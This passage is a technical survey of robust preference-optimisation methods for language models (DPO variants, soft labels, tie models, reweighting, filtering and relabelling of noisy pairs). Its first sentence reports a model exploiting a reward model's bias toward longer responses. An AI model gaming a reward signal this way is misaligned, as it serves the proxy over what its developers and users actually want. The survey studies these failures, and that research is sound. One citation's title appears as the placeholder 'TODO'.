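In online training, chat responses grew longer as the model exploited the reward model's bias towards longer responses. On mathematics, the model's next-token predictions became much more concentrated in every run that updated the copy generating the responses. Lanchantin and colleagues could not rule out the same change in offline DPO, because there they measured concentration on responses from the unchanged copy.

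### The part played by an explicit preference model

Iterative DPO usually alternates between sampling responses, labelling them with a separate preference model, and training on the new pairs. Its success is puzzling if the preference model was trained on the original pairs, because the model then adds no new information. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that the preference model itself explains part of the gain.

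An explicit preference model gives each response a single score, whereas DPO's implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios over tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on Anthropic's dialogues, starting from the same fine-tuned Pythia model. A larger reward model provided the true preferences. The explicit model estimated preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward and was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 new responses.

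Their offline method, DP3O, uses the explicit model without sampling anything new. Let p̂ be that model's probability that the recorded winner is better, and let w be the weight given to the recorded label. The training target is

t = w + (1 − w) · p̂,

and the loss is −t log σ(m) − (1 − t) log σ(−m). The margin on an isolated pair now stops at log(t/(1 − t)). With w = 0, this is 0.41 if p̂ is 0.6 and −1.39 if p̂ is 0.2, so the explicit model can overrule a label. At w = 1 the method is ordinary DPO.

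Taken together, several experiments on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model separate the two influences. The win rates are averages over comparisons with the fine-tuned starting model and with the dataset's preferred responses.

| Method | Fresh responses | Explicit preference model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | No | 63.3% |
| DP3O | No | Yes | 68.0% |
| Iterative DPO, labelled by its own implicit reward | Yes | No | 66.8% |
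| Iterative DPO | Yes | Yes | 72.7% |
| Iterative DP3O | Yes | Yes | 74.3% |

Fresh responses and the explicit model each helped alone, and they helped most together. Zhang and colleagues report no error bars for these figures, so the smaller differences are uncertain. DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, compared with 0.92 for DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO. Its advantage was smaller in larger offline tests. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.6% with Mistral-7B, compared with 15.1% for DPO, and 19.3% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 18.2% for DPO.

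A further experiment suggests why an explicit model helps. Zhang and colleagues randomised the training labels and trained both kinds of model for three epochs. DPO's training loss fell almost to zero while its loss on correctly labelled test pairs rose, so it had memorised the labels. The explicit model's loss stayed near the level expected from guessing.

The paper attributes the difference in memorisation to the output layer, which has about 2,000 parameters in the explicit reward model and 103 million in the language model. But the two models also share a backbone with over a billion parameters, so the output layer's size may not fully explain the difference. Small changes in the probabilities of hundreds of tokens also add up in the implicit reward, which could let DPO fit labels in fewer steps. The experiment shows what each model memorises under the same training recipe, but not what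 it could memorise with more training.

### Wrong labels make a separate contribution

Over-optimisation can occur without label errors, because correct labels do not stop the model from favouring responses that the data do not cover. The 27-sequence experiment used one correct preference, and no label has to be wrong in the four-response example. In the mathematics runs, a checker compared each answer with a known solution, yet offline DPO finished about five points behind online DPO.

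Quality does not always fall when the labels are clean. In the film-review experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues, DPO's score stayed level with clean labels and dropped partway through training only with flipped ones. The Reddit summaries have an unknown rate of label errors, which may have contributed to the decline on that dataset.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of flips by adding them to their Pythia experiment:

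| Added flips | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

Even the first row has noisy labels. Zhang and colleagues drew them at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, and about 30% disagreed with the true reward before any were flipped. Flipping labels raises that share to about 42% in the second row and 48% in the third, where the labels are barely better than chance.

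Iterative DPO went from best to worst because its preference model was trained on the flipped labels and then mislabelled new responses. With 45% added flips, its win rate fell from 19.3% after the first round to 12.8% and then 11.3% in later rounds. New responses improve coverage, but if the preference model labels them badly, each round trains the policy further on wrong preferences.

*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses poor coverage and corrupted labels together. It keeps χPO's z + log z but replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss on the predicted preference probability. The squared error on a probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how much a single flipped label can add to the loss.

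## Training on graded preferences and ties

Binary preference labels don't record how much better the winning response is. If each pair also has a grade, a developer can set a small target margin for weak preferences and a large one for strong preferences. The grade might be the share of raters who chose a response, the gap between the two responses' scores, or a reward model's estimate of the preference probability.

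### A soft label has a finite best margin

Let t be the probability that the recorded winner is better. Training on this soft label means minimising the same loss as DP3O,

−t log σ(m) − (1 − t) log σ(−m) = −log σ(m) + (1 − t)m.

The pull on the margin is t − σ(m), which is zero at m = log(t/(1 − t)). For t = 0.6, that is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A hard label on the same pair sets t to 1, and the pull stays positive at every finite margin:

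| Margin | Loss, hard label | Loss, soft label of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.41 | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 1.249 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 4.000 |

With the soft label, a margin of 3 is worse than no training. Uniform label smoothing is the special case in which every pair has the same t.

Vote shares are the most direct source of t, but a few raters can agree unanimously by chance, which makes the target infinite again. Adding one imaginary vote for each response keeps the target finite. Five votes out of five then count as six out of seven, which gives a target of 1.79.

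### Fitting the margins of a reward model

Fisch and colleagues take the grade from a reward model. They first train the model on the preference pairs, then fit the language model's margin to the reward gap:

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m)²,

where m is the margin of y₁ over y₂. The loss is lowest when m equals the gap. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of both terms and leaves the loss the same, so a flipped label can do harm only through its effect on the reward model. Scoring the dataset takes one pass before training, and the reward model can be larger than the language model.

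They argue for the method by pointing out how little a model must do to minimise the DPO loss. In the simplified setting where they proved that every margin goes to infinity, a model minimises the loss if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response any probability above zero. Such a model can almost never produce the preferred responses and put nearly all its probability on text outside the dataset.

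A simplified model that counts words and ignores their order illustrates what such text might look like. Suppose the preferred response is "good good film" and the rejected one is "good dull film". "Good" has the largest difference in counts (preferred minus rejected), so continued training moves probability from the preferred response to "good good good". Fisch and colleagues prove that the preferred response loses probability in this way, and does so faster when the two responses are similar.

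Finite reward gaps rule out the zero-probability solutions. Fisch and colleagues also prove that their loss has the same optimum as RLHF if the training pairs cover every possible response. Real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses. On a finite dataset, the loss fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, so both probabilities can fall.

They therefore add a penalty, γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which rises when the language model stops producing outputs that the reference model produces. In the full version, several reward models supply targets, and each training batch uses the one the language model already fits best. Together with the penalty, this approximates choosing the language model that does best under the least favourable reward model in the set.

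Reward gaps also add up across comparisons, but IPO's fixed target does not account for this. If a beats b and b beats c, IPO with a target of ½ per pair puts a margin of 1 between a and c. Adding the label "a beats c" reduces that margin to ⅔, even though the new label agrees with the others. If the targets are reward gaps instead, adding the third comparison leaves the margin unchanged.

To test the method, Fisch and colleagues relabelled Reddit summaries with an "oracle" reward model and selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share of pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. The oracle tended to favour longer summaries. When the pairs favoured shorter summaries, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and distilling a set of five reward models worked best. When the pairs strongly favoured longer summaries, distilling a single reward model worked best.

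These labels all agreed with the oracle, so the experiment tests a skewed selection of pairs and gives little evidence about flipped or arbitrary labels. Fisch and colleagues also had to know that length was the problem, because they trained the five reward models on subsets with different length biases. A set made from different checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain.

The benefit was small on Anthropic's helpfulness data, which had no added bias. The win rate against the SFT model was 65.8% with five reward models, 65.6% with one and 64.2% with DPO. In a direct comparison, the version with one reward model and DPO each won 48.2% of the time.

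### Adding score gaps to the loss

Datasets such as UltraFeedback already contain scores, which DPO throws away. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, keep the recorded label and use the score gap Δ between winner and loser as extra evidence. Their first loss, RDPO, is

−log σ(m − (β/β₁)Δ),

where a smaller β₁ expresses more trust in the scores. The gap shifts the sigmoid. With β = β₁, the initial pull is 0.95 for a gap of 3 and 0.5, the same as DPO's, for a gap of 0. A near-tie thus gets a weaker push than a clear win but still has no finite best margin.

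Their second loss, ML-RDPO, does have one:

−log σ(m) + (Δ − m)² / (2V),

where V is the assumed variance of the errors in the score gaps. For Δ = 0.4, the best margin is about 0.73 at V = 1 and 0.404 at V = 0.01. Viano and colleagues used V = 0.01 in their main experiments, so the scores largely determined the result and the method came close to Fisch and colleagues' distillation.

The guarantee for RDPO is that, up to a constant, its shortfall from the best model is at most

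√(C · min(E_DPO, E_score)).

C measures how well the data cover the worst-covered model that training could choose. E_score is the mean squared error of the score gaps, and E_DPO is the error term in the known bound for DPO. E_DPO shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of pairs, but grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Accurate scores therefore help most when there are few pairs. Inaccurate scores do not worsen the bound, but only if β₁ is set according to the ratio of the two errors, which a developer does not know. The proof also limits how far margins can move, and adding a penalty to encourage staying within this limit improved two of the models in practice.

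ML-RDPO's guarantee avoids the exponential dependence on the reward range when V is small. However, it assumes that errors in the score gaps are normally distributed around the true gap. A judge that consistently overrates long answers violates this assumption.

Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and compared them with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO did best in three of the six tests and came second or third in the others. ML-RDPO did best in two. They tuned the weight on the scores using one of the three models but left DPO's β at 0.1, which gives their methods a slight advantage.

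They then swapped the winner's and loser's scores in 10% or 30% of pairs. RDPO was almost unaffected at β₁ = 1/10 but deteriorated quickly at β₁ = 1/40. The formula explains the difference. For a swapped gap of 3, the initial pull towards the correct winner is 0.05 at β₁ = 1/10, the lower level of trust, and 0.000006 at β₁ = 1/40, the higher one.

This test left the preference labels unchanged, so errors in the scores did not affect them. In UltraFeedback, the labels are derived from the scores, so a real scoring error can reverse both the label and the gap, leaving RDPO with no other evidence to correct it. If the reversed gap is small, the damage in ML-RDPO is limited because the target in the wrong direction is also small.

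### Raising the target for subtle differences

Rho's margin-adaptive DPO also varies the strength of training by pair, but it strengthens weak preferences. Let h be a reward model's estimate of the gap in favour of the recorded winner. The method multiplies the DPO loss by

w = σ(c · h) / σ(h),

where c is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones. If labels follow Bradley-Terry with gap h, the best margin is c · h on average over many labels. At h = 0.5 and c = 4, the target is 2, which turns a 62% preference into an 88% one.

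A pair with a single recorded label has no finite target for its margin, because its loss is still DPO's loss multiplied by a positive weight. The weight makes labels that agree with the reward model count more. In the same example, it is 1.42 if the label agrees and 0.32 if it disagrees.

Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Reddit summaries and measured wins minus losses in percentage points, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the summaries was swapped. Margin-adaptive DPO beat DPO by 31 to 35 points and beat β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch, by 2 to 11. DPO scored 42 to 45 points against the untuned model. Dampening the large gaps alone raised this to 48–52, and amplifying the small gaps alone raised it to 80–83.

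This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that weak preferences should get small targets. Either the small gaps contained real differences that DPO was learning too slowly, or much of the gain came from discounting labels that disagreed with the reward model. The ablation cannot separate these explanations, because amplification both speeds up learning from small gaps and discounts those labels. Rho also inverted the labels of confident pairs until inverted pairs made up 30% of the data, but measured only gradient stability, not output quality. Gradients stayed stable because the method returns to ordinary DPO weights on strongly contradicted labels.

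### Giving ties their own probability

Bradley-Terry has two outcomes, so a rater who sees no difference must pick a winner or leave the pair out. Two extensions from statistics add a third outcome. The Rao-Kupper model (1967) supposes that raters cannot perceive differences below a threshold α:

P(win) = σ(m − α), P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(m − α) · σ(−m − α).

The Davidson model (1970) makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

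P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m) + 2νe^(−m/2)), P(tie) = 2νe^(−m/2) · P(win).

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, put DPO's margin, m, into the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, which both allow ties. They set α = log 3 in Rao-Kupper and ν = 1 in Davidson, so that two equal responses tie half the time. At m = 3, the chance of a tie falls to 11% under Rao-Kupper and 30% under Davidson. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, developed another extension of Bradley-Terry for three-way labels (win, tie or loss).

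Training minimises −log P(win) on clear pairs and −log P(tie) on tied ones. The table compares the resulting pull on a tied pair's margin with the pull from the standard DPO loss. A positive number means the loss increases the margin in favour of the response listed first.

| Margin | DPO, first response marked as winner | DPO, both orders included equally | Rao-Kupper tie | Davidson tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
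| 0 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.27 | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| 3 | +0.05 | −0.45 | −0.85 | −0.32 |

Giving a tied pair one arbitrary label drives the margin up without limit, while the other three treatments bring it back to zero. Including the pair in both orders is equivalent to using a soft label of 0.5, so a developer can get most of this behaviour without a new loss.

The tie models still put no upper limit on the margin of a clear win. At a margin of m = 3, the gradient on a pair labelled as a win has magnitude 0.13 under Rao-Kupper and 0.18 under Davidson, compared with 0.05 under DPO. If a pair is wrongly labelled as a clear win because its preference was flipped, these losses push the model in the wrong direction harder than DPO does.

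### Adding ties or discarding them

Discarding close pairs is common. Chen and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose developers dropped pairs with similar responses, and Qwen2, whose developers kept only the best and worst of several samples. To test alternatives to discarding, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tie. For Chinese to English, this gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind.

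Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, kept the model closer to the reference model but made translation worse at nearly every distance from it. Near-random labels on similar pairs partly cancel, so ties hold margins down much as random label flips do. When either tie model was used with the same pairs, quality matched that of DPO trained on clear pairs alone, at a smaller KL divergence. Results were similar for French translation and for Reddit summaries, where a DPO model's own margins determined which pairs counted as ties.

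Margins on new translation pairs show what discarding ties leaves unlearned. These are means and standard deviations at β = 0.1:

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, ties discarded | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, ties given a winner | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper, ties marked | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson, ties marked | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The mean for tied pairs is near zero in every row, but the spread is very large when ties are discarded. In that case, the model predicted a near-certain preference for one response or the other in most tied pairs. Removing ambiguous pairs from the dataset therefore does not make a model neutral on such pairs later.

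All of these ties came from automatic scores, and Chen and colleagues knew of no large dataset in which people had marked ties. MultiPref, whose raters could declare ties, would now allow a test with human judgements. Chen and colleagues also used only one random seed and did not tune α or ν.

In the published version of the paper, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) extend the method to translation and mathematical reasoning and report better results than DPO. According to Chen's conference slides, they treated a translation pair as tied if different metrics disagreed about the winner. For GSM8K, they sampled eight solutions to each problem and, if all eight were correct, paired two at random as a tie. The GSM8K rule is the cleanest of these definitions because both answers are known to be right, although one explanation may still be better than the other.

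### Ties that discourage shortcuts

Ties can also help under the unchanged DPO loss if neither response is systematically marked as the winner. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies features such as length that predict the winner in training without making a response better. Correct labels do not stop DPO from relying on these features. If two equally good responses differ in length, labelling the winner at random, or labelling each response the winner once, pushes the margin between them towards zero, which the model can achieve only by relying less on length.

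The accompanying post, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, describes a test in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose between two hotels. In training, irrelevant details such as the street number correlated almost perfectly with a hotel's true value.

| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
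| With 30% ties, small differences in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties, large differences in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Chen and colleagues' result seems to show the opposite, but they labelled the response with the higher automatic score as the winner, so any bias in the metric stayed in the labels. They also tested on data like the training set, where relying on a shortcut doesn't hurt performance. The hotel task is artificial, and its designers could construct exact or nearly exact ties. In ordinary writing, someone must first judge that two responses are equally good.

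Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, show that a tie with two-way labels has no effect if the model already gives it a margin of zero. They train a model on the clear pairs, measure its margins on candidate ties, and keep those with the largest absolute margins. This reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties. The margin is only a proxy for a tie's usefulness, and the method assumes that the candidates really are ties. If a judge has wrongly labelled a clear win as a tie, the pair's large margin makes it more likely to be selected.

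### Errors and disagreement behind a grade

A reward model learns from the same labels as DPO and can pass on their errors as precise-looking targets. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested still favoured one response on pairs that most MultiPref raters had called ties. This preference was equivalent to a margin of 0.66 to 1.15, whereas a tie implies a margin of zero. Distilling such a model prevents infinite margins but still teaches the language model to prefer one response in a tied pair.

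Scores also lack a natural scale. One point on a judge's scale could mean a slight preference or an overwhelming one, and the conversion to a margin depends on a setting such as β₁. Viano and colleagues acknowledge that ratings are harder to collect than comparisons and can be noisier. ML-RDPO needs fewer ratings because it can use ordinary preference labels where scores are missing, and it still beat DPO with Mistral-7B when half of the pairs had no score. Both of their methods use only the gap between scores, so they treat a pair of excellent responses the same as a pair of terrible ones with an equal gap.

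Averaging can hide a conflict between groups. If half of the raters score response A at 9 and B at 1, and the other half do the reverse, both responses average 5, just as they would if everyone had given both a 5. A tie model or a soft label of 0.5 would keep the margin at zero in both cases. This is sensible when raters have no preference, but when the groups disagree, it preserves the reference model's balance between the groups' preferred responses. PLC-DPO's inferred tie state has the same limitation.

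Ratings preserve how strongly people prefer an answer, which votes lose. In the college-advice example, information about grants lost the vote but had a higher average rating, so a target based on average ratings would favour it. Averaging requires one rater's 10 to mean the same as another's, and the resulting model would still give most users an answer they like less.

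## Weighting, dropping and relabelling individual pairs

Soft labels and tie models need more than a single label per pair, such as several votes or a score. When a dataset has no such information, a developer can still look for signs that a label is wrong. The usual sign is a strongly negative margin m, which means that the model in training favours the response marked as rejected. The developer can then reduce the pair's weight, drop the pair or reverse its label.

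### Giving contradicted pairs less weight

DPO gives its largest weight, σ(−m), to the pairs that contradict the model most. Dr. DPO, from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, counteracts this with the loss

−β′ · log(average over pairs of σ(m)^(1/β′)),

where β′ is a new setting, separate from β. Each pair's weight becomes

σ(−m) · σ(m)^(1/β′) / (average over pairs of σ(m)^(1/β′)).

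At the default β′ = 1, the loss is minus the log of the average predicted probability, whereas DPO takes minus the log of each pair's probability and then averages. One badly contradicted pair can therefore raise DPO's loss a great deal but lower the average probability only slightly. As β′ grows, the loss approaches DPO's.

Wu and colleagues give an example with two pairs, where log σ(m) is −0.1 for the correctly labelled pair and −1.0 for the flipped one. At β′ = 0.1, the second factor is 2.0 for the correctly labelled pair and almost zero for the flipped one. At β′ = 1, the same formula gives 1.42 and 0.58.

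They derive the loss from distributionally robust optimisation, which normally trains a model on the reweighting of its data that it fits worst. Their objective instead reweights the data so that the recorded labels fit better, so it helps only if the labels the model already fits well are mostly correct.

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, adds a bounded term to DPO's loss:

4α/(1 + α)² · [−log σ(m) + α · σ(−m)].

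The factor in front keeps the largest possible weight at 1, and a larger α makes the method more conservative. The table compares the pull on the margin, using α = 14 as in the paper's main experiments. For Dr. DPO, it assumes β′ = 1 and an average σ(m) of 0.6 across the dataset.

| Margin | DPO | Dr. DPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
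| 1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Both methods concentrate training on pairs whose two responses the model scores about equally. This limits the damage from flipped labels that contradict a clear preference, but it gives near-ties a relatively large share of training.

The weights also change what the model learns from a group of similar pairs. Suppose 60% of the labels in a group favour one kind of response, and all the pairs share one margin. The best margin under DPO is 0.41, which reproduces the 60–40 split. Under ROPO it is 2.04, which corresponds to an 88% preference. With Dr. DPO at β′ = 1, the upward and downward pushes on the margin are proportional to 0.6 and 0.4 at every margin, so it grows without limit in the majority's favour.

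Such a loss is useful if the 40% are random errors. Liang and colleagues prove that the added term in ROPO has the same optimum with or without flipped labels, at any flip rate below 50%. But if the 40% sincerely prefer the other response, the loss exaggerates the majority's preference. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly to protect minority views. They found that a smaller α worked better for dialogue and a larger one for summaries, where quality is less a matter of taste.

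Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO with Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues. With 40% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO ordered 58.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 55.2% for DPO. Their win rates against the dataset's preferred responses were 61.7% and 49.0%. Without added flips, Dr. DPO ordered more test pairs correctly, but its win rate was only 56.7%. Flipping labels is unlikely to have improved the model, so these win rates probably contain a good deal of sampling error. The best β′ fell as the flip rate rose, so the default may need tuning.

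### Capping extremes and learning the weights

Winsorised DPO, or wDPO, is named after winsorising, a statistical technique that replaces extreme values with a less extreme limit. In DPO, the effect depends on whether the limit applies to a pair's weight or its loss. Limiting the weight to 0.7 would leave a pair at m = −3 with a push of 0.7 instead of 0.95. Limiting the loss to 1.5 would reduce the push to zero, because a constant loss has no gradient, so the pair would be dropped for as long as its margin stayed below about −1.25.

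*CompassDPO* (2026), the revised version of the wDPO paper, presents the method as a way to stabilise safety training. The method uses DPO's implicit reward margin to limit the distortion that unreliable comparisons cause within a batch, without needing a separate reward model.

A different approach is to learn the weights. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, show what the weights would have to achieve. Let q be the share of recorded labels that favour a response, g₊ the weight on those labels and g₋ the weight on the opposite ones. The best shared margin is

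log(q/(1 − q)) + log(g₊/g₋).

For a 90% preference with 20% of labels flipped, raising DPO's margin from 1.05 to the clean 2.20 requires weighting the majority labels 3.2 times as heavily as the minority labels. Giving both labels the same weight leaves the optimum unchanged, so lowering the weight of a group of doubtful pairs doesn't correct their direction.

In Qu and colleagues' method, a small network sets each pair's weight from the sum and difference of the two responses' implicit rewards. Training such a network normally requires pairs with trusted labels. They avoid this by translating each prompt into Chinese and back, and training the network so that the language model orders the two responses the same way for both wordings. But consistency is weak evidence of correctness, because a model that always favours the longer response would also be consistent.

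### Removing the pairs with the highest loss

ROPO also removes pairs. It allows each pair a weight between 0 and 1, fixes the sum of the weights, and minimises the weighted loss. The optimal weights are all exactly 0 or 1, which amounts to dropping the pairs with the highest loss. ROPO alternates between training and filtering, and Liang and colleagues recommend dropping 20% of the pairs.

High DPO loss is a poor guide to flipped labels. Suppose 60% of raters prefer each better response and 30% of labels are flipped. A perfectly fitted DPO model then assigns a probability of only 54% to correct labels and 46% to flipped ones. Prediction errors of four percentage points in opposite directions would erase the difference in loss. ROPO's added term pushes predictions away from 50%, which separates correct labels from flipped ones more clearly.

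Liang and colleagues tested how well ROPO and DPO losses identify flipped labels, using Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries. Labels were flipped in 60% of the fifth of pairs with the highest ROPO loss, but in only about 34% of the fifth with the highest DPO loss. With DPO, the losses of clean and flipped pairs also became more similar as training continued. Filtering by ROPO loss still discarded many pairs whose labels had not been flipped.

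To avoid losing the prompts as well, ROPO samples new responses for them. It forms new pairs that treat the original responses as better than the samples, then keeps the new pair with the lowest loss for each prompt. Win rates for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback show how much each part contributes:

| Training | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
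| ROPO loss only | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| With filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| With filtering and new responses | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of their method, but the loss function accounts for more of the improvement at both flip rates. They acknowledge that filtering out a fixed 20% of pairs can remove too many or too few, because the true error rate is usually unknown.

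Another loss, Hölder-DPO, includes a score that detects mislabelled pairs without a clean validation set. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) reports that removing the detected pairs from widely used datasets improved results for several training methods.

### When the difficult pairs are correct

A high loss can also mean that a pair is difficult. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that such pairs can harm training even when their labels are right. They counted the training steps a model needed before its margin on a held-out pair rose above 0.4 and stayed there. Across 40 runs with four models and different training subsets, models learned 300 held-out pairs in much the same order.

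Measuring this for a whole dataset would take a lot of compute, so they used validation loss instead. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and calculated its loss on each pair in the other half. They did this for three random splits and averaged the three losses for each pair. The average had a rank correlation of at least 0.92 with the number of steps needed. Each pair is scored only by models that were not trained on it, so memorising a flipped label cannot lower that pair's loss.

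Including the difficult pairs in UltraFeedback lowered win rates by 9.4% across four models. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as presenting them from easiest to hardest, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones.

Gao and colleagues tested whether those pairs were mislabelled by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% in a smaller, high-quality dataset, but quality still declined. Reversing all the labels would reduce the number of errors only if more than half were wrong. If 30% were wrong, it would raise the error rate to 70%. The test therefore rules out that most of these pairs were mislabelled, but not that a substantial minority were.

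A second test supports their explanation more directly. On UltraFeedback, reversing only the labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 15.4%, while dropping the hardest half of the pairs raised it to 27.1%. Llama-3-8B's win rate rose from 18.2% to 19.1% with relabelling and to 24.9% with dropping. Gao and colleagues chose to keep half of the pairs after seeing results on the same AlpacaEval prompts, which probably exaggerates the gain from dropping somewhat.

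The best share of pairs to keep also depended on model size, rising from 64% for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters to 81% with 14 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model benefited less from the 3-billion-parameter model's difficulty scores than from its own. A pair can thus be too difficult for one model but useful to another, which a wrong label would not explain.

Gao and colleagues report that their method of selecting easy pairs favours longer responses, a drawback they attribute to bias in the data. This may be because a model quickly learns to predict winners from length, so pairs in which the longer response wins look easy and the filter keeps more of them.

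RAPPO (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*) also leaves out the hardest pairs, which Zhu and colleagues regard as the most ambiguous. They argue that such pairs can dominate the gradient when the reference model fits human preferences poorly. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, RAPPO scored 0.693 for helpfulness, 34.8% higher than DPO, and 0.357 for harmlessness, 21.0% lower than DPO. They describe their results as consistent gains, so a lower harmlessness score presumably means less harm.

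Both filters select pairs by difficulty. The CHES-score filter instead selects them by the similarity of the model's internal representations, and it targets likelihood displacement rather than wrong labels.

### Reversing labels with a second model

Reversing a flipped label recovers information that dropping the pair would lose. PerpCorrect does this with a separate surrogate model, before the main training begins. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, calculate for each pair

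PPLDiff = log PPL(x, y_w) − log PPL(x, y_l),

where log PPL is the average negative log-probability per token of the prompt and response together. A high value means that the surrogate finds the recorded winner less likely than the loser, which suggests a flipped label.

With an ordinary language model, this score is useless for the purpose. Kong and colleagues found that the values for clean and flipped pairs overlapped completely, centred on zero. They therefore train the surrogate with DPO on about 50 pairs with trusted labels, after which the values form two overlapping groups. The procedure then repeats these steps:

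1. Fit two normal distributions to the values, one for clean and one for flipped pairs, as mirror images around zero.
2. Select the pairs with the most extreme values and reverse the labels of those that look flipped.
3. Train the surrogate on these pairs and the trusted ones, then calculate the values again.

Finally, Kong and colleagues reverse every label whose value lies above the point where the two curves cross. Suppose, for example, that 20% of labels are flipped and the correct and flipped groups have means of −1 and +1. If both groups have a standard deviation of 1, the curves cross at 0.69 and about 11% of labels are still wrong after correction. If the standard deviation is 0.5, about 2% are still wrong. The repeated training helps by moving the two groups further apart.

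The mirror-image assumption does not account for near-ties. The values of near-ties should be close to zero whichever response the label favours, so in this example most would keep their arbitrary labels. One of the two test datasets, Golden HH, may also have made detection easier. Its preferred responses are newer, higher-quality replacements for the originals, so the surrogate could find flips by learning to recognise the newer style.

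### Estimating how reliable each rater is

*RE-PO* (2025) treats the correctness of each label as an unknown and estimates it during training. Its motivation includes differences in expertise and low-effort or hostile raters, so it gives each rater k a reliability η, the probability that this rater's label is correct. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability of σ(m), the chance that the label is correct follows from Bayes' rule:

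w = ησ(m) / (ησ(m) + (1 − η)σ(−m)).

The method alternates between calculating w for every label and updating the model and the reliabilities. The model trains on w as a soft label. With η = 0.8 and m = −3, w is 0.17, so the reversed order gets 83% of the weight.

This is milder than relabelling. The push on the margin is w − σ(m), which is positive whenever the rater's reliability η is above one half, however strongly the model disagrees with the label. At m = −3 the push is 0.17 − 0.05 = 0.12, compared with 0.95 for DPO, so other pairs have more influence on the shared weights. A label pushes the margin down only when η is below one half.

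Rater reliabilities use information that a single pair's margin doesn't contain. A careless rater's labels will contradict the model much more often than a careful rater's. But estimating them requires a record of who supplied each label, which many public datasets lack. A rater with unusual but consistent tastes would also look unreliable.

### Routing one pair through PLC-DPO

PLC-DPO, the method of Cho and colleagues, can push a pair in the opposite direction or towards a tie. It uses margins that DPO calculates anyway, so it adds almost no computing time.

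The typical size of a margin changes during training. PLC-DPO therefore keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation s of the margins, and calculates a standardised margin:

z = (m − μ) / s.

It then gives each pair three scores:

- **Clean:** log π_clean + z/τ_dir
- **Flipped:** log π_flip − z/τ_dir
- **Tied:** log π_tie − |z|/τ_tie

Here the π terms are starting weights for the three states, and the temperatures τ determine how strongly the margin affects the scores. A softmax turns the scores into routing weights q that add up to one. Each state has its own loss:

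- **Clean:** −log σ(m), the DPO loss
- **Flipped:** −log σ(−m), the DPO loss with the label reversed
- **Tied:** log(1 + e^|m|), which is lowest when the margin is zero

The average of these losses, weighted by q, is the corrected loss L_PLC. Training uses a mixture of this and the ordinary loss:

(1 − γC) · L_DPO + γC · L_PLC, where C = ((largest q − ⅓) / ⅔)^κ.

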